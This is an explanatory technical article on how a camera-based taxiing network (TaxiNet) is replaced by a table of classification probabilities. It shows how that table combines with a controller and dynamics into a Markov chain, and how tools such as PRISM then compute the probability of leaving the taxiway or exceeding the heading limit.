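# Modelling neural network perception as classes and transition probabilities to analyse the safety of autonomous systems

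## Why replace a perception network with a table of probabilities?

Formal verification of an autonomous vehicle means building a mathematical model of the vehicle and computing from it whether the vehicle will break a stated safety rule, or how likely it is to do so. This is hard for vehicles that steer by camera, because they rely on a perception network, a neural network that estimates the vehicle's position from a camera image. Neither the network nor the stream of images has a description simple enough to put in the model. Since 2021 a few research groups have replaced both with a small table that gives, for each true position, the probability of each estimate the network might produce. The resulting model is finite, and standard software can compute the probability of an accident from it.

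### Once round the loop

Much of this work uses TaxiNet, a Boeing research network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the aircraft's camera takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and TaxiNet, which has 24 layers, estimates two numbers from it. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line in metres. The heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft left, right or straight on. The aircraft then moves according to its dynamics, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

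The sensor, perception network, controller and dynamics form a closed-loop system, in which each position estimate affects what the camera photographs next. The controller never receives the true position. If TaxiNet places the aircraft two metres left of where it really is, the controller steers right to correct an offset that does not exist, and the camera takes its next picture from a place the aircraft would not otherwise have reached.

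Boeing supplied two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, where the taxiway ends, and must point no more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it is difficult to bring back from a larger angle. The analysis concerns the error probability, which is the chance that an aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight, breaks either limit within a given number of steps.

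### Why test accuracy does not answer the question

Developers already measure how often a network is right. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's outputs into a few coarse ranges and compared them with the truth on 11,108 test images. The network had the right range 62.39% of the time for cross-track error and 69.99% of the time for heading error. You can't conclude from an error rate of about a third that the aircraft would run off the pavement, or even from 99% accuracy that it would be safe.

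One reason is that some perception errors are more dangerous than others. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a spot at the roadside where there may be a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop for a pedestrian. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for an object while the car is still far away, little harm follows, because the controller slows down for objects too. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for empty space, the car speeds up. An accuracy score counts both errors equally. The danger also depends on speed, because the car can change its speed by only one unit per step, and a faster car travels further between observations, so it has fewer chances to recover. With the paper's illustrative error rates,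 the probability of stopping correctly generally fell as the starting speed rose.

The order of the errors matters as well. In the controller and dynamics that Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote for TaxiNet, suppose the aircraft is on the line, pointing straight, and the network wrongly reports that the nose points left. The controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up right of the line with its nose to the right. Three correct estimates in a row would bring it back to where it started. But if the network repeats its mistake, reporting "on the line, nose to the left" a second time, the controller steers right again and the aircraft breaks the heading limit. Two wrong estimates can therefore be harmless or break the heading limit depending on what comes between them, which accuracy doesn't measure.

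Research on driving software has also found a gap between results on recorded data and performance in a closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says this is partly because recorded data contain the situations that an expert driver got into, whereas a system in a closed loop faces the situations that its own behaviour produced. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven driving planners on both kinds of test. The average distance between a planner's path and the recorded one had a rank correlation of −0.36 with its score in simulated driving, and the planner with the smallest distance came second to last in the simulation. The correlation is not statistically significant, and seven planners are too few to show that no relationship exists. A newer score, which also uses recorded data but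 penalises collisions and leaving the road, had a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners, so it would be wrong to dismiss tests on recorded data. However, these results are for planners rather than perception networks, and even a perfect rank correlation would only put the systems in order, without showing how often any of them crashes.

### Why not verify the real network?

Existing tools for verifying neural networks take a bounded region of inputs and compute bounds on the outputs. Other tools combine those bounds step by step to enclose every state the vehicle could reach. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) shows how images make this approach harder. A taxiing controller that receives the position directly has two inputs, while the paper's image-based controller has 128, even though its images are tiny. One of TaxiNet's full colour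 pictures holds 216,000 values. The networks may also have millions of parameters.

Suppose the tools could cope with that. They would still need to know which inputs to consider. Which pictures can the camera produce from three metres left of the line? Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, who worked on automatic landing, call the lack of a mathematical model connecting the aircraft's position to the camera image a central challenge. Without such a model a verifier has to allow for every arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which no camera would ever deliver, and some of those will make any network fail. As late as September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, described the vision-based case as largely open, with the modelling of sensor and scene as the main obstacle. (Their own remedy,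 a learned generator of images, is one of the rival methods.)

The same position can also produce many different images, and the network's estimate can change with the image. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an earlier TaxiNet on a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft left the runway 9.1% of the time. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Performance fluctuated as the shadow moved, and the fluctuation disappeared when the researchers turned shadows off in the simulator.

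Fremont and colleagues then reran the failures they had found, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every failure disappeared, even though they required the aircraft to get within 1.5 m of the line and stay there, which is stricter than the 8 m limit. In that system, at least, the danger came entirely from perception, the part that nobody can model directly.

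### The substitution

The way out is to notice that the controller never handles an image. It handles an estimate. All the rest of the system needs from the camera and the network, therefore, is how probable each estimate is in each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues write this as

$$\alpha(s, s_{est}) = \Pr_{img \sim c(s)}\,[\,p(img) = s_{est}\,]$$

where $s$ is the true state, $c(s)$ is the distribution of images that the camera may deliver in that state, $p$ is the network, and $s_{est}$ is an estimate. Camera and network disappear together into $\alpha$, a map from each true state to a probability distribution over estimates.

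Nobody knows $c(s)$, but developers can estimate $\alpha$ without it. They run the network on test images whose true state they know and count its answers. The counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. Dividing each row by its total gives the perception table, which is an empirical estimate of $\alpha$. For example, on test images where the aircraft pointed left, TaxiNet reported left 95.7% of the time, straight 4.3% and right never. These three rates reflect the combined effects of the shadows, the weather, the lens and the network's 24 layers, with conditions weighted by how often they appeared in the test images.

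The size of the table depends on the number of classes, so a larger network doesn't need a larger table. Building the table requires only the ability to run the network. The table doesn't involve the controller, so an engineer who changes the steering logic can keep it and recompute the rest of the analysis. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the approach as compressing all the complexity of the sensor into a finite model.

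However, the resulting probability describes the model, and it applies to the aircraft only as far as the model's assumptions hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) objects that the error rates in a related model, also based on a confusion matrix, are fitted to data and may be lower than the true rates, in which case the analysis could pass an unsafe system.

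### What kind of model is left

A table needs finitely many rows, but TaxiNet performs *regression*, meaning it outputs a number from a continuous range, such as 1.7 m. A network that performs *classification* picks from a fixed list, such as "left", "centre" or "right". To use the table, the analyst has to group TaxiNet's outputs into classes.

Once both states and estimates are finite, the closed-loop system becomes a *Markov chain*. This is a finite set of states with a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$, where the probabilities out of any state sum to 1 and depend on nothing but the present state. Here is an invented one, for an aircraft that can be at the centre of the taxiway, near the edge, or off it:

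| From | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of being off the taxiway within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already "off". From any other state, the aircraft takes one step and has $k-1$ left, so

$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x_{k-1}(s'), \qquad x_0(\text{centre}) = x_0(\text{edge}) = 0.$$

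From the centre this gives 0 for one step, 0.01 for two and 0.021 for three.

*Probabilistic model checking* is this kind of calculation done by software, for models that may be very much larger and for any property that the analyst can state formally. PRISM is a widely used program for it; Storm is another. The analyst states the property in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of states, with operators such as F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". A *reachability property* asks whether the system ever gets to certain states. In the syntax that PRISM's *The P operator* describes, the question about the toy taxiway is

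`P=? [ F<=3 "off" ]`

or in words: what is the probability of reaching "off" within three steps? The answer is 0.021. Leave out the bound `<=3` and the answer becomes 1, because an aircraft that taxies for ever in this model will sooner or later leave the taxiway. An error probability means little without its number of steps.

Some influences have no known probability. For example, a gust may strike whenever the aircraft is near the edge, but how often is unknown. If one does, the probabilities for the next step become 0.5 for the centre, 0.2 for the edge and 0.3 for off. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) can model this by treating "gust" and "no gust" as a choice with no probability attached. The query `Pmax=?` then returns the highest probability over every way of making the choices. For the same three steps, the result is 0.063, three times the figure in calm air.

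### Where the method came from

Badithela and colleagues published the basic construction in 2021. For each state of the car and each label the network might give the roadside object, their algorithm looks up the state to which the controller would move the car and adds the label's probability to that transition. It sums the probabilities of labels that lead to the same move, so confusions that don't change the car's behaviour don't affect the result. They proved that the probability computed on the resulting Markov chain equals the probability that the system, as they define it, satisfies its specification. Their setting had a single stationary object, and only its class was uncertain.

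A group centred on the University of York and Carnegie Mellon University searched for controllers that would meet a requirement despite the network's errors, rather than analysing a given controller (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*). An example requirement is that a warehouse robot finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.75. They also split the test data according to whether separate checks rated the network's output as trustworthy, and made a confusion matrix for each part, so that a controller could react differently to doubtful outputs. In simulated journeys, the gap between predicted and observed results shrank as the journeys got longer. This offers some reassurance about the models, although the test images and the journeys came from the same simulator.

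Several of the same researchers, with co-authors at NASA Ames and Boeing, reused this method in the TaxiNet study of 2023. The study computed error probabilities for a fixed controller instead of searching for one, and added confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images. Later papers have mostly changed the table itself. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, and *Interval POMDP Shielding* replaces the single probabilities with ranges.

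## How does a continuous output become a set of classes?

To fill in a perception table for TaxiNet, one must first decide which of the network's numerical outputs belong to the same class. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the range of each output into a few intervals. Without changing the network, they then treat it as a classifier that returns the interval containing the number.

The researchers divided the continuous output into classes mainly because the controller in their model steers by a coarse position and makes no use of the difference between 1.7 m and 1.8 m. Model checkers such as PRISM also need a finite set of states. Classes make errors easier to count as well. It is easy to count how many pictures taken left of the line produced the output "centre", whereas almost every continuous estimate is wrong by some amount and exactly the same error almost never occurs twice. The researchers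 left continuous controllers and outputs to future work.

### Where the cuts fall

The outer edges of the classes are the safety limits, 8 m and 35 degrees on either side. Within these limits, Păsăreanu and colleagues defined five classes of cross-track error, each 3.2 m wide, and three of heading error, each about 23.3 degrees wide. Negative numbers mean left. The last two columns come from their counts on the 11,108 test images.

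| Output | Class | Range | Test images | Right class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error | Far left | −8.0 m to just under −4.8 m | 398 | 25.4% |
| | Left | −4.8 m to just under −1.6 m | 2,693 | 36.8% |
| | Centre | −1.6 m to 1.6 m | 4,084 | 84.2% |
| | Right | just over 1.6 m to 4.8 m | 3,304 | 65.8% |
| | Far right | just over 4.8 m to 8.0 m | 629 | 35.6% |
| Heading error | Nose left | −35.0° to just under −11.67° | 2,101 | 95.7% |
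| | Straight | −11.67° to 11.66° | 7,035 | 67.5% |
| | Nose right | just over 11.66° to 35.0° | 1,972 | 51.6% |

Equal widths are a convention. Nothing about the aircraft or the network changes at 1.6 m. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* describes an alternative, which is to place the cuts so that every class holds the same number of data points. For TaxiNet's cross-track error that would mean about 2,200 images per class instead of anything from 398 to 4,084, but the cuts would then follow the test data rather than the taxiway. In that paper's own experiment, with a simulated braking system, the choice of method made little or no difference. (In studies of cars, the classes more often follow from the safety requirement or from the distance to an object.)

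The aircraft in the model can also be in a state outside all these classes, labelled −1, which means it has broken a safety limit. TaxiNet never outputs this state, because a normalisation step keeps its estimates within the two limits. Even if the aircraft's wheels were on the grass, the estimate would be 8 m at most. The model reaches −1 through the aircraft's movement. For example, if the aircraft is far left with its nose to the left, and a wrong estimate makes the controller go straight on, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The run ends there, so the perception table needs neither a row nor a column for −1.

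### The same errors, measured twice

TaxiNet is a regression network with a mean absolute error of 1.185 m for cross-track error and 7.86 degrees for heading error. When the same outputs on the same images are sorted into classes, 62.39% are correct for cross-track error and 69.99% for heading error. These accuracies sound bad, although the regression errors sound tolerable on a taxiway 16 m wide.

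They differ because a class error has no size. Here are three invented readings:

| True offset | Estimate | Error | True class | Reported class | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.7 m | 0.2 m | Centre | Right | Wrong |
| −1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | Centre | Centre | Correct |
| 1.7 m | 4.7 m | 3.0 m | Right | Right | Correct |

The 20 cm error counts in full because it crosses a class boundary, while an error fifteen times as large is not counted because it stays within one class. This is true even in the second row, where the network puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the line.

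A rough calculation connects mean error to accuracy. If the true positions are spread evenly over a class of width $w$, an error of size $e$ smaller than $w$ pushes the estimate over a boundary with probability $e/w$. For cross-track error this is 1.185/3.2, or 0.37, which predicts an accuracy of 63%. For heading error it is 7.86/23.3, or 0.34, which predicts 66%. Both are close to the measured figures. The predictions are also close when Păsăreanu and colleagues add a run-time guard, a check that rejects unreliable outputs. The guard removed 1,983 of the images, the mean errors fell to 1.07 m and 6.39 degrees, and the accuracies rose to 65.78% and 76%, compared with predictions of 67% and 73%. Some of this agreement must be luck, given how much the accuracy varies from class to class. But the 62% accuracy does depend partly on where the class boundaries were placed. With classes half as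 wide, the same outputs would be much less accurate, and with a single class they would be 100% accurate.

The counts give some information about the size of the errors. Of the 4,178 wrong cross-track answers, 93% fall in the class next to the true one, and each of those could be off by anything from a centimetre to almost 6.4 m. The other 311 skip a class, so they must be off by more than 3.2 m. These include the 152 far-left images, out of 398, that TaxiNet placed in the centre.

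The counts also show the direction of the errors, which a mean absolute error does not. Of TaxiNet's 3,534 misclassifications when the aircraft was outside the centre class, 3,507 placed it in a class nearer the line. The normalisation step makes this inevitable for the two outermost classes, but the left and right classes have the same bias. This is the worse direction for an error, because an aircraft that seems closer to the line than it is may get no correction.

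In 211 of the 1,972 images with the nose to the right, TaxiNet reported that it pointed left, an error of more than 23 degrees. The network confused left and right of the line in eight images. Păsăreanu and colleagues' remark that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking left of the line for right of it, is therefore nearly true of position but not of heading.

### What reaches the controller

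Whether the lost detail matters depends on what the controller would have done with it. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave theirs these rules:

| Reported position | Nose left | Straight | Nose right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Straight on |
| Centre | Turn right | Straight on | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Straight on | Turn left | Turn left |

This controller doesn't distinguish "left" from "far left", or "right" from "far right". TaxiNet confused one of these pairs in 418 test images, and none of these mistakes could affect the steering. If they count as correct, cross-track accuracy rises from 62.39% to 66.15% overall, and from 35.6% to 76.0% for the far-right class.

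The true position still needs all five classes, because an aircraft can leave the taxiway in one move from the far-left class but not from the left class. So the table could have five rows and only three columns and still give the same Markov chain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* allows this by letting the set of estimates differ from the set of states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* states the general principle that only the outputs relevant to decisions should be recorded.

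It follows that cutting up the output costs nothing if the real controller also acts only on the class. Let $\kappa(y)$ be the class of the estimate $y$, and suppose the controller's command is $g(\kappa(y))$. Then for any true state $s$ and command $u$,

$$\Pr[u \mid s] = \sum_{k\,:\,g(k)=u} \Pr[\kappa(y) = k \mid s].$$

The right-hand side contains only class probabilities, so the exact value of $y$ adds nothing. (The true position is a separate matter, because error rates may vary between two places in the same class.)

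Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a system that meets this condition. They simulated a small wheeled robot on a taxiway and trained a new network as a classifier from the start, with five outputs for the offset and three for the heading. The agent acts on these classes, so there is no finer output to discard. Some information is lost in training instead, because the standard loss function they used depends only on the probability given to the true class. It penalises mistaking far left for far right as much as mistaking it for left.

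Other TaxiNet studies use controllers that do need the number. Fremont and colleagues fed the estimates to a handwritten controller that outputs a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses *proportional control*, in which the correction grows with the estimated error. So does *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for verifying neural networks by sampling. Its steering angle is

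$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta,$$

where $p$ is the estimated cross-track error in metres and $\theta$ the estimated heading error in degrees. For an aircraft that seems to point straight, estimates of 0.1 m, 1.5 m and 1.7 m give steering angles of −0.07, −1.11 and −1.26 degrees. The class-based controller goes straight on for 0.1 m and 1.5 m and turns left for 1.7 m. It ignores the large difference and reacts strongly to the small one.

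This can make the network look worse than it would be in practice. If a network always reads 1 m too far to the right, an aircraft under proportional control would settle about 1 m left of the line, which is safe. In a perception table, the same bias gives the wrong class for about 31% of evenly spread positions in the centre (1 m out of 3.2 m), and each of those errors can trigger an unnecessary turn. The table can also hide large errors that stay within a class. The probabilities from the 2023 study therefore apply to an aircraft with a three-command controller. For a proportional controller they are approximate, and we can't tell from the table alone whether they are too high or too low.

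The classes also limit which requirements an analyst can check, because a requirement's limit has to fall on a boundary between classes. The classes were defined so that the 8 m limit does. The stricter 1.5 m limit in the study by Fremont and colleagues is close to the 1.6 m edge of the centre class, apparently by accident. TaxiNet's five classes can't express the requirement *SAVER* tested, which was that an aircraft starting 5 m off the line should be within 1 m of it after 100 m of taxiing, with a likelihood of at least 90%. The aircraft did not meet this requirement when noise was added to the images.

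### One table or two

Păsăreanu and colleagues made a separate table for each of TaxiNet's outputs, with 25 entries for cross-track error and 9 for heading error. The model multiplies them. If the true classes are $c$ and $h$ and the reported ones $c'$ and $h'$, then

$$\alpha\big((c,h),(c',h')\big) = \alpha_{cte}(c,c')\;\alpha_{he}(h,h').$$

Using separate tables for position and heading assumes that an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. It also assumes that heading errors don't depend on the aircraft's position and that position errors don't depend on its heading. The researchers say they did this for simplicity and that a joint table would be more precise. A joint table has a row and a column for each of the 15 combinations of position and heading, so it has 225 entries.

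The assumption fails for TaxiNet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* prints part of a joint table for the same data, split into bright and dark images, and the two halves can be added together to test the assumption. For images in which the aircraft pointed straight and TaxiNet reported the centre class, the separate heading table implies a 30.4% chance that TaxiNet also reported "nose left", wherever the aircraft was. The actual figure was 30.6% (665 of 2,172 images) when the aircraft was in the centre, but 76.1% (804 of 1,056) when it was in the left class. Lighting doesn't explain the gap, because in the bright images alone the two figures are 4.2% and 44.8%.

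An aircraft left of the line and pointing straight should turn right, but the controller fails to turn if TaxiNet reports "centre, straight". With separate tables, the probability of that report is 0.627 × 0.675, or 42%. The joint counts put it at 15% or less. They also put "centre, nose left" at 30% or more, instead of 19%. That report is wrong about both position and heading, but the two errors cancel out and the controller correctly turns right. Separate tables therefore make the system look worse than it is in this state. The effect could be the opposite in other states, and the overall error probability depends on all of them.

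A joint table avoids this problem but leaves fewer images for each entry. The 11,108 images give an average of 444 per entry in the separate cross-track table and 1,234 in the heading table, but only 49 in the joint one. The far-left class averages about nine per entry, since its 398 images are divided among three true headings and 15 possible predictions. Collecting balanced data helps only partly. Scarbro and colleagues balanced theirs across the classes, but after training and calibration they had 15% of 5,500 images left for testing, or about 55 for each of the 15 states.

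An analyst interested in only one controller could avoid much of this by counting the controller's commands instead of the network's estimates. The table would have 15 rows and three columns, with an average of 247 images per entry, and would include every combination of errors that affects the steering. However, the analyst would have to rebuild it whenever the controller changed.

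## How is the closed-loop model built and checked?

The model of the taxiing aircraft has three parts: a perception table, the controller's rules, and a rule for how the aircraft moves after each command. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the table from Boeing's test images and wrote the other two parts themselves. Together the parts form a Markov chain. Each move in the chain is one trip round the loop, from picture to estimate to command to new position, and the chain is small enough to follow by hand for a move or two.

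### From counts to probabilities

Let $C[k,k']$ be the number of test images with true class $k$ that the network put in class $k'$. Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated perception table:

$$\alpha(k,k') = \frac{C[k,k']}{\sum_{j} C[k,j]}.$$

Here are the counts for TaxiNet's heading output on the 11,108 images, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported nose left | Reported nose right |
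|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Nose left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Nose right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The first entry, for example, is 4,748 divided by the row total of 7,035. Boeing supplied more than three times as many pictures of a straight heading as of either other heading, but this doesn't skew the entries because each row is divided by its own total. The model itself determines how often the aircraft points straight.

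The same division gives the table for position:

| True position | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

A count of zero becomes a probability of zero. No nose-left image produced the answer "nose right", so the model treats that mistake as impossible, on the strength of 2,101 pictures. (Confidence intervals are one way to allow for the limited number of images.)

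### How the aircraft moves

The dynamics model the aircraft's motion as steps between the same coarse classes of position and heading. When the controller steers straight, an aircraft with a straight heading stays in the same classes, while one pointing to a side shifts one position class to that side. A turn from a straight heading moves both heading and position one class in the direction of the turn. A turn against the direction of the nose straightens the heading and leaves the position unchanged.

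Two kinds of move end the run. A turn further in the direction the nose already points exceeds the 35-degree limit, and a sideways shift outward from one of the outermost classes takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

These rules are cruder than the motion of any real aircraft, but they are consistent with the class boundaries. They describe a turn of exactly one class width, about 23.3 degrees, and a sideways shift of exactly one class width, 3.2 m. For example, the nose-right class begins just above 11.66 degrees, so an aircraft in that class reaches or passes the 35-degree limit if it turns another 23.3 degrees to the right.

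Before adding any probabilities, an analyst can check that the controller and dynamics are sound when perception is perfect. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for a closely related model of the same aircraft. They replaced the network with one that always returns the true class, and an automatic search found no way to reach an error. The five-class model passes the same test. With correct estimates, the controller brings the aircraft back to the line, pointing straight, in at most four moves from any state. Any error probability in the full model therefore comes from the perception table.

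### Joining the parts

Let $g$ be the controller, which turns an estimate into a command, and $f$ the dynamics, which turn a state and a command into the next state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* sets out the composition as a sum over estimates. In the notation used here, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{s_{est}} \alpha(s, s_{est})\,\big[\,f(s, g(s_{est})) = s'\,\big],$$

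where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum therefore collects the probabilities of all the estimates that send the aircraft from $s$ to $s'$.

The true state $s$ appears twice in the formula, and the estimate appears only inside $g$. The estimate determines the command, which then moves the aircraft from its true state.

The controller must have no memory for the result to be a Markov chain, and this one reacts only to the latest estimate. A controller that averaged its last three estimates would still fit the method, but each state would have to include the earlier estimates the controller still needs, which would multiply the number of states. Random movement is easier to include. Scarbro and colleagues, who reuse the TaxiNet classes, give the dynamics a success probability of 0.9 and divide the other 0.1 equally between two kinds of failure.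 The square bracket in the formula then becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

### Two moves by hand

When the aircraft is in the centre class and pointing straight, TaxiNet can return nine combinations of position and heading. Each probability below is the product of one entry from the position table and one from the heading table, and is followed by the controller's command.

| Reported position | Reported straight | Reported nose left | Reported nose right |
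|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.007, turn right | 0.003, turn right | 0.0002, straight on |
| Centre | 0.568, straight on | 0.256, turn right | 0.018, turn left |
| Right | 0.100, turn left | 0.045, straight on | 0.003, turn left |

Adding up the cells for each command gives the first row of the Markov chain:

| Command | Probability | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.614 | Centre, straight |
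| Turn right | 0.266 | Right, nose right |
| Turn left | 0.121 | Left, nose left |

(To four decimals, the three figures are 0.6136, 0.2658 and 0.1207, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.) The network estimates both position and heading correctly with probability 0.568, but the command is right with probability 0.614. Most of the difference is the 0.045 in the bottom row, where the network places the aircraft too far right and its nose too far left, and the command is still right because the two errors cancel.

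No limit can break on the first move, since the aircraft starts with a straight nose and two full classes between it and either edge. On the second move the heading limit can break. Take the aircraft that has turned right by mistake and now stands right of the line with its nose to the right. It breaks the limit if the controller orders another right turn, which happens if the network reports

- the centre and nose left, with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363, or
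- left of the line and either straight or nose left, with probability 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0005.

Together these make 0.0368. The aircraft that turned left by mistake is far safer. A second left turn would need the network to report it right of the line, which has a probability of 0.001, and also to report its heading as straight, which has a probability of 0.043. The network never mistook nose left for nose right in the test images, so no other report leads to that turn. The chance of breaking the heading limit on the second move is therefore

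$$0.2658 \times 0.0368 + 0.1207 \times 0.00004 = 0.0098,$$

or about 1 in 100. Almost all of it comes from the first product, and in 97% of those cases the first wrong turn began with a straight heading reported as nose left.

The results also depend heavily on a single entry. TaxiNet classifies a straight heading as nose left 30.4% of the time and as nose right 2.1% of the time. If both rates were 2.1%, the chance of a mistaken right turn on the first move would fall from 0.266 to 0.027, and the chance of breaking the limit on the second move would fall from 0.0098 to 0.0010.

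### What the model checker does with more moves

The hand calculation multiplies a row of probabilities by a matrix. If $x$ holds the probability of each state now and $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, then $xP$ holds the probabilities after one move and $xP^H$ those after $H$ moves. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* makes the error state *absorbing*, meaning the chain never leaves it. The error state's entry in $xP^H$ is therefore the probability of failure by move $H$.

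Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote a short program in PRISM's modelling language. Each row of the perception table becomes one line of the program, which picks the estimate at random using the probabilities in that row. Similar lines describe the controller's rules and the dynamics. From this program, PRISM computes the transition matrix and the set of states reachable from the start. Two of the 15 combinations of position and heading are unreachable when the aircraft starts on the line: far left pointing right, and far right pointing left. An aircraft reaches the far left by travelling left, and it straightens before it can point the other way.

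A single move of the aircraft takes several steps in the program. In the full code that Păsăreanu and colleagues published, a program counter variable takes the model through five stages in order: the place for an optional run-time guard, the position estimate, the heading estimate, the command and the movement. A step bound in a query counts these steps, so `F<=3` covers less than one move.

The researchers avoided it by building the horizon into the model. A second counter, `k`, starts at 1 and goes up by one with each completed move, and the aircraft can only move while `k` is below a constant `N`. Setting `N` to 30 therefore allows 29 moves. The queries themselves need no bound:

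`P=? [ F cte=-1 ]`

`P=? [ F he=-1 ]`

Here `cte` and `he` are the true classes of position and heading, and −1 marks a broken limit. The first query computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and the second computes the probability that it breaks the heading limit. Without the counter, both queries would cover an endless run, and the two probabilities would add up to 1.

For queries with a step bound, PRISM multiplies matrices and vectors, as above. For queries without one, it first finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves a system of linear equations for the rest. These equations are easy to solve in this model because the counter only goes up. The chain therefore never returns to an earlier state, and solving the equations amounts to working backwards from the last move.

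### The results for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted both probabilities against `N` for an aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight. The table below shows the results of applying their published probabilities and rules one move at a time, without the run-time guard.

| Moves | `N` | Left the taxiway | Broke the heading limit | Still within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
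| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.825 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.157 | 0.188 | 0.655 |

A run ends as soon as the aircraft breaks either limit, so no run counts in both columns, and the two columns add up to the error probability. The taxiway column therefore leaves out runs in which the aircraft turned too far first and would later have left the taxiway.

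An aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The most likely three-move route, by far, is a mistaken right turn followed by two moves straight ahead when the controller should have turned left. After the first few moves the risk is nearly constant, with about 2.3% of the aircraft still within the limits breaking one on each move. The probability that an aircraft has broken a limit by move 29 is about 0.47.

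The failure rate of nearly half is not a credible estimate for a real aeroplane. The modelled controller has only three commands, every turn is 23 degrees, and the model multiplies separate tables for position and heading although their errors are connected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification*, which reports similarly high figures for some of its scenarios, says to treat such probabilities with caution because they describe high-level abstractions of the systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis "average-case" rather than worst-case and say it is useful for checking whether the system is at least safe on average, which the modelled system is not, given the figures above.

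The researchers say a short horizon is enough because a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway, and this controller only has to get the aircraft from one to the next. However, the model doesn't specify how long a move takes or how far the aircraft travels in it, so an error probability per move can't be converted into one per kilometre. An aircraft with its nose between 11.67 and 35 degrees off the line must roll about 6 to 16 m to shift 3.2 m sideways, which suggests that 29 moves would cover a few hundred metres.

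With `N` at 30, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway for the version with the run-time guard. The other queries took about as long. Badithela and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm have handled Markov chains with billions of states, so much larger models are within reach.

Finer classes would therefore add little computing time. In *Assumption Generation*, the model of controller and dynamics has 99 states with three position classes and 92,709 with 101. The amount of data is the tighter limit. With 101 position classes and three headings, a joint table would cover 303 combinations and have 91,809 entries, about eight for every image in Boeing's test set.

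### What the errors do inside the loop

Developers can use the confusion matrix to find a network's weaknesses before they run a model checker. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that TaxiNet did best on images from the centre of the taxiway, and attributed this to training mostly on runs that followed the centre line. It also did better when the nose pointed left (95.7%) than when it pointed right (51.6%), and they suggested the camera's position as a possible cause. Adding training images of the weak cases would be the natural remedy.

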